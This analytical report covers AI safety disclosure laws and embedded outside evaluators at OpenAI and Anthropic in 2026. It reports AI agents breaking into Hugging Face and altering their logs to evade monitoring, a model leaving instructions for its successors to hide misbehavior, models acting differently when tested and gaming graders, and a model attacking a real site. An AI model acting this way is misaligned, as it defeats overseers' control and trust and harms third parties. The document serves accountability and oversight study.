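The British Nimrod aircraft in Haddon-Cave's review caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the aircraft about a year and a half earlier, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it with an outside adviser's support.

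*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for more than thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry at handover. The safety case also contained a wrong assessment of the fire hazard in the part of the aircraft where the fire probably started. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

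This is weak evidence about publication, since the safety case was written for the ministry and not for the public. But it shows that a duty to produce a document, a customer with the power to reject it and an independent adviser can all be in place without anyone examining the product itself. An AI company that reasons from the good behavior of its earlier models is making an argument similar to "it has flown for thirty years", but with a far shorter record.

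Haddon-Cave did not conclude that safety cases should be abolished. The form had worked badly because people filled it in badly, and an AI law that required a better form would still depend on how well people filled it in.

### What the law adds

Three sets of rules now require large AI developers to disclose some safety information. The main duties in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which legislators rewrote along similar lines before it took effect, applies from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with stricter duties for the most capable ones. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since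 August 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarizes the risk assessments and any outsiders' part in them | The safety framework and similar reports | A summary of the training data. Safety documents go to officials, and companies that signed the code of practice publish summaries where needed |
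| Must the company follow its own rules? | Yes | Yes | The law itself requires it to assess and reduce severe risks. Signatories of the code also commit to following their frameworks |
| Incident reports | To the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | To the state within 72 hours | To officials without undue delay, which the code sets at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
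| Cost of a false statement | Up to $1 million per violation, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | For misleading officials, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

California's most important addition is the duty of companies to comply with their own frameworks. A company that broke its framework in 2025 faced only criticism. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* made this point about Grok Code Fast 1 in the week the governor signed the bill.

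SB 53 also addresses silent revisions by requiring a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found no explanation for why xAI dropped its numerical limit on lying in June 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the law, unless the change was not "material" or xAI gave its reasons somewhere Zhu did not look.

But under SB 53, a company still chooses the rules it must follow and can weaken them at any time if it gives a reason. The EU law is stricter because it requires developers to reduce severe risks whatever their frameworks contain. A summary that satisfies SB 53 can also leave out the number of test questions, the error rates and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. This is the first of the three gaps, since the California legislature wanted "timely and accurate information"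 but did not require the details readers need to judge accuracy.

The threat of a fine can give readers some reason to believe a claim they can't check. Suppose a company can earn an extra $50 million by overstating its safeguards and launching early, with a one in five chance of getting caught. SB 53 caps the fine for one false statement at $1 million, so the expected fine is at most $200,000. In the EU, a company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million for misleading officials, which is an expected fine of up to €120 million at the same odds. The SB 53 fine wouldn't change the company's decision by itself, but the EU fine might. The company would also have to consider lawsuits and its reputation.

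Late amendments weakened the bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also meant that assessments of models companies use internally would not be made public. Developers now send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. OpenAI's agents were doing internal work when they broke into Hugging Face.

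### The first alleged breach

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for hacking. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's framework required models at that level to have extra safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it judged this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

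OpenAI based that judgment on indirect tests and its own experts, and admitted it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the public rankings for it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the framework and did not find it ambiguous.

The ambiguity matters legally as well as morally, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers a company's statements about its compliance but not a failure to comply. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI could be liable for the release even if it sincerely believed it had complied. If courts instead interpret unclear wording in companies' favor, every company will have a reason to write unclearly. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires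 so little. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have been announced by December 2026.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face led to much more government activity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Around the same time, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry, and the attorneys general of 15 other states were seeking information from OpenAI (Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*).

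California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure conditions under constant oversight, when in fact it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

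SB 53 prohibits roughly this kind of misleading assurance and broken policy, but the complaint's heading cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta could still rely on SB 53 in the suit, because in California a business practice that breaks another law can count as unfair competition. The older laws also offer him more than SB 53 does. He wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is seeking a civil penalty of only $2,500 per violation. But 400 violations would add up to $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation, and courts can count violations by the number of people misled.

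Another possible reason is that SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nothing public suggests that the break-in caused either kind of harm. The closest fit is the category for a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, since the agents tried to alter their logs. But such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The late amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

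The public can't check whether OpenAI reported it anyway. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, on the ground that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair reason to withhold details of an unrepaired weakness, but a less convincing reason to withhold the date of an incident or the name of the company.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office in response to the subpoena that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It voluntarily published six cases in September, though the two figures may not be counts of the same thing. Bonta complains that, despite the subpoena, OpenAI otherwise sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

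Four days before Bonta, four nonprofits had brought their own unfair-competition suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' warnings about catastrophe and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent it. Private plaintiffs face more obstacles than the state does. As *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* explains, they must show that the conduct cost them money, and they can win court orders or restitution but not civil penalties.

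Both suits show that published statements can become evidence, which gives companies a reason to make them true, but also to make fewer of them. The plaintiffs quote Anthropic and OpenAI at length because both have said a lot about danger. A rival that had published nothing would have been harder to sue this way.

### Disclosure instead of stronger rules

Critics of SB 53 argue that it replaced a better bill. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* contrasts it with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have prohibited the release of some dangerous models. The governor vetoed SB 1047, and its successor requires companies to describe what they do but not to prove that it works. The essay argues that such a rule would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight". By that argument, the state is also taking part in what Schneier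 calls security theater. The essay attributes the choice of disclosure partly to the companies' political influence, since disclosure requires some work from them but does not threaten their business.

The order of events weakens the strongest form of this criticism. SB 1047 failed a year before SB 53 passed, so disclosure did not defeat it. The realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law. But SB 53 does override any local ordinance adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, could not pass a stricter rule of its own.

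Supporters reply that legislators can't write good technical standards until they know what happens inside the companies. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), SB 53 grew out of a state report that recommended basing AI policy on empirical research and giving the public more information. The legislature acknowledged in the bill that further laws might be necessary. A standard fixed in 2024 might have concentrated on public releases, but the worst known incidents of 2026 happened before release.

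California went further within a year. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked the state to require monitoring and stronger security while companies train and test their models. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes an executive who thinks these requirements would burden smaller rivals. OpenAI made the same argument when it opposed state rules in 2025. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the governor had signed two more bills on AI safeguards by early October. Both Illinois and California have turned to outside audits.

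This supports the view that disclosure laws don't prevent stronger laws, but it is poor evidence that they lead to stronger laws. Legislators learned about the break-in from the companies' public statements, and the confidential reports that SB 53 requires played no visible role. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will combine and anonymize the reports, so legislators may learn how many incidents companies reported without the public learning which companies reported them.

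## Do outside assessors supply the missing proof?

Disclosure laws mostly rely on companies to describe themselves. A reader who doubts a company's claims, such as those about misconduct during training, can't check them, but an outside assessor with access to the company's records can. Suppose a company says serious misconduct almost never occurred in a training run that produced a million transcripts. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, an assessor who read 3,000 transcripts picked at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If the company picked the 3,000, the assessor would learn very little about the rest.

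### What independence requires

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its systems and staff. How much such a person can prove depends on the terms of the arrangement:

- Who pays. An assessor that lives on the company's fees risks them with every unwelcome report.
- Who chooses the questions. A company that knows where its weak spots are can steer an honest assessor away from them.
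- What the assessor can see. The finished model shows how it behaves now, while training records can show why.
- Whom the assessor may talk to. Employees know about the test that was dropped or the alarm that everyone ignored, which may not be in any file.
- Who controls publication. A finding that stays inside the company may lead to a repair, but it proves nothing to anyone else.

Being paid by the company doesn't by itself disqualify an assessor. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but American law limits what else those accountants can sell them. Congress added many of the limits in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor had earned more from advising the company than from auditing it. AI evaluators have no comparable rules. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks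 who will pay for the evaluators' work and says they need a viable business model.

### Why the finished model is not enough

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. Their tests of GPT-5 covered deception, hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods, among other things, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*.

Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that assessors need to start earlier because a model that has learned to hide bad behavior can look like one that never had it. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested, and that as reinforcement learning went on, they could increasingly favor what the grader seemed to reward over what the user asked for. An assessor who sees only the final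 model may therefore be measuring how well it has learned to pass assessments.

Training records can reveal problems that tests of the finished model miss. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, had begun leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehavior from users. OpenAI's own staff discovered this, so it doesn't show that outsiders are necessary, but an outsider who tested only the finished Sol might have missed it. The article also gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research: a model may score well on a test of whether it resists shutdown because its developer trained it to pass that test, and only someone with the training data can find out.

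Companies also use models internally long before release, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during that period. Many researchers, including some at Apollo, believe permanent outside observers could have prevented the break-in. That seems a little optimistic, because OpenAI's own staff had seen the alerts and let the work continue. An outsider with no power to stop the run would have had to persuade the same people, although one with the right to publish would have been harder to ignore.

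METR had already tried a partial remedy with several companies at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company shared its most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies instead of individual launches, and it intends to do so again periodically. In return, each company could approve which of its non-public facts appeared in the report.

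### From a pledge to four agreements

Dario Amodei pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, in an essay that also called for slower development of advanced models. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access."

Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before the assessors published them. Security researchers routinely give software companies such time. But a delay that hides a weakness from attackers can also hide it from customers until after a launch, so the length of the delay matters.

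On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and a company could meet the auditing commitment with much less than Altman had promised, for example by hiring a firm to review its written procedures.

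METR and Redwood Research had already tested embedding on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, each placed one researcher at OpenAI to examine how the company monitors its agents, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about. When they announced the results in October, they had not verified OpenAI's fixes. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

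Two researchers working for three weeks found faults that the company's much larger staff had missed, which is good evidence that embedding outside assessors can work. The summary is much less useful to the public for judging how serious those faults were.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them pilots. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He welcomes the program and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but says the program does not meet the pledge.

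### The four sets of terms

Each assessor got a different assignment, as OpenAI's announcement and the assessors' own describe:

| | What it examines | What it may see | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Relevant code, data and training records, plus selected models at several stages of training | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
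| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and fix faults | Internal models and systems, through Goodfire's own analysis tools | Some findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a second assessment of monitoring planned | Samples of the model during training, transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
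| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents | A report on released models only |

METR has the most freedom to choose its questions. It can set its own priorities and change its searches as it learns more, within the training run the agreement covers. But OpenAI says in a footnote, noticed by Mother Jones, that this assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had written that outsiders running their own experiments would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee doing similar work.

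Apollo will assess four claims that OpenAI hopes to make: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This is a good setup because each claim could turn out to be false. An outside check of the fourth is especially useful because OpenAI has admitted that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

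Access is narrower than the list of topics suggests. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavorable. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

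Transluce is also the clearest about money. It and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, equipment and desks. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for a company to criticize a client it may one day sell itself to.

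These efforts are small. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### What OpenAI may remove

Apollo says OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can then tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

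The word "simply" leaves some room for dispute, because a damaging fact about an unreleased model will nearly always be confidential too. If Apollo found that one of OpenAI's monitors missed half the cases it should have caught, OpenAI could not object just because the figure was embarrassing, but it could object that the figure would help attackers, which might be true. Apollo could presumably still publish its conclusion and say that OpenAI had removed the evidence, but readers would then have to take Apollo's word instead of OpenAI's.

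Conversations with employees have a stricter rule. Apollo can't publish information based on them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a safeguard for a weekend. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it can also keep true accounts from being published when a company's logs are too poor to verify them.

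Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". Read literally, that phrase covers almost everything an embedded assessor learns. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of management but still part of OpenAI's governance.

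Transluce may never publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it has access to at least one of them. OpenAI's worst known failures of 2026 happened during internal work. The committee will get the complete, unredacted findings, so if Transluce discovers a serious fault in an internal model, some people with power over OpenAI should hear about it, but the public will not.

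The right to report refusals matters because readers of a system card usually can't tell what is missing from it. Grossman and Milgrom's argument that readers can infer bad news from a company's silence works only if readers notice the silence. An assessor who can write "we asked for this and OpenAI said no" shows them what was withheld. METR and Redwood did not have this right in the summer, so the November terms are an improvement in this respect.

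### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic made the first pledge and chose a very different kind of assessor, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. As described, this arrangement is much closer to what Altman promised than anything in OpenAI's November agreements.

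But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture clearly has such business with Anthropic. The signatories may compete with Accenture for this work, but their rule resembles the limits that American legislators imposed on accountants after Enron.

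Anthropic has promised wide access to an assessor that has a reason to keep Anthropic happy, while OpenAI has given narrower access to assessors that are mostly more independent. It is hard to say which is worse without seeing the assessments each produces. A large consulting firm may be good at checking whether staff followed a procedure but less good at detecting whether a model is hiding something.

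Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding. It is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR is investigating the breaches by Anthropic's Claude models. By early December, Amodei had published a second essay on pacing AI development. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, says the essay proposes five elements for legislation and describes steps Anthropic has already taken on its own.

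### Three dismissals

In October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with assessors, it fired three employees who had worked on safety. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

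Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalizing their contracts. It announced the contracts about a month later.

The two explanations for the dismissals can both be true. An employee who tells an evaluator more than the company has approved may be both breaking a confidentiality rule and helping the evaluation. OpenAI has some reason for strict rules, since AI companies fear that evaluators could pass proprietary information to rivals. No public evidence shows what the three employees shared, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

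The three dismissals at OpenAI affect other employees regardless of who was right. An embedded evaluator relies on people to volunteer information that nobody thought to ask for, and any employee considering this now has to take the dismissals into account.

### "Employee-like access"

Some of the November assessors may never hear from such people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report on Boise State Public Radio, that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's researchers can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved, but they have to bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack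 messages, where employees might discuss a safeguard with one another.

Korbak thinks embedded auditing will work only if auditors have the same access as employees and are not hired for a specific job. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, argues that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what assessors investigate or can set different terms for each assessor.

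OpenAI replied that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help develop good practice. It also said assessors can ask to talk to employees not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its main safety claims.

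Beginning with pilots is reasonable when nobody has done this before, but the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why OpenAI fell short of a standard its own chief executive had set two months earlier. Evaluators have also started to write standards. One is AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Transluce will use it to describe its working conditions. (The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also Transluce's head of governance.) A standard written by evaluators will favor evaluators, but OpenAI could have used it as a starting point.

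In December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. According to *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (Elbadil, 2026), Roon, the OpenAI employee who had defended iterative deployment, answered that the part in question was the entire training run of a frontier model. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

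Even if roon is right, one training run would not be enough for the assessment Apollo announced. It could show whether training encouraged subversion, but not whether models attempted subversion once employees were using them. The public learned of the disagreement within three weeks of the announcement because the agreement lets Apollo talk about its limits, and Apollo did so while still depending on OpenAI for access.

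No report from the November agreements appears to have come out by early December, when Transluce's six weeks were only due to begin. Apollo's four months run well into 2027.

### Assessors make mistakes too

An independent outside assessor can still miss the problem. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, their researchers had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The team was candid about this, but it means the investigation's detection rate is also unknown.

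Assessors can also cause the problems they are supposed to find. Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers, had a test environment that was supposed to be sealed off but could reach the public internet. In one OpenAI test, a fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real site as if it were part of the exercise. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular later attributed the incidents its customers had disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario. Companies that hire the same assessor can therefore be affected by the same mistake. The column suggests recording the exact configuration of every test so that customers can later find out whether a fault affected them.

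Embedding assessors does little to solve the scientific difficulties. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to systems of interacting agents.

### Audits by law and tests in secret

A company is free to end a voluntary agreement or not renew it. Illinois will remove part of that freedom under SB 315, which requires annual outside audits from 2028. California considered outside checks in two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, and is set to have a registry of AI auditors.

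An annual requirement prevents a company from skipping the audit in a bad year, when it would most want to. A registry can make it easier to find out who the auditors are. Neither measure ensures that an auditor sees the right records or knows how to read them. If the company picks its auditor from a long list, auditors will have a commercial reason to be easy to work with, as accountants did.

The federal government tests some models before release, but in secret. Secrecy is sensible for the details of a test on biological weapons, and officials can still warn the company privately about what they find. But a reader who learns that the government tested a model doesn't know whether the model did well or whether the company changed anything as a result. Britain's AI Security Institute published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, including how often the model succeeded and what the simulation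 left out, so governments can do at least some testing in the open.

### When an audit becomes theater

The November assessors are supposed to look at models and transcripts, an advantage over the audits of paperwork that Michael Power criticized in *The Audit Society*. But an audit can also become theater if the auditor sees too little or if bad findings never become public.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's monitoring has a serious fault. An assessor with wide access would find the fault 80% of the time, one with narrow access would find it 20% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. After a clean report from the first assessor, the chance of a fault drops to about 5%. After a clean report from the second, it is still about 17%. If the company can also get half of the second assessor's bad findings removed without readers knowing, the chance is about 18%, so the public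 learns almost nothing from the audit.

The company can label all three reports "independently assessed". Readers can tell them apart only if the assessor explains what it was allowed to see and what the company removed, so Apollo's and Transluce's right to describe their limits matters a great deal. Such an explanation won't help people who read only the company's summary.

An annual audit is also weak because the company knows when the auditors are coming and what they asked for last time. It can spend the year preparing those records while the danger shifts to areas they don't cover.
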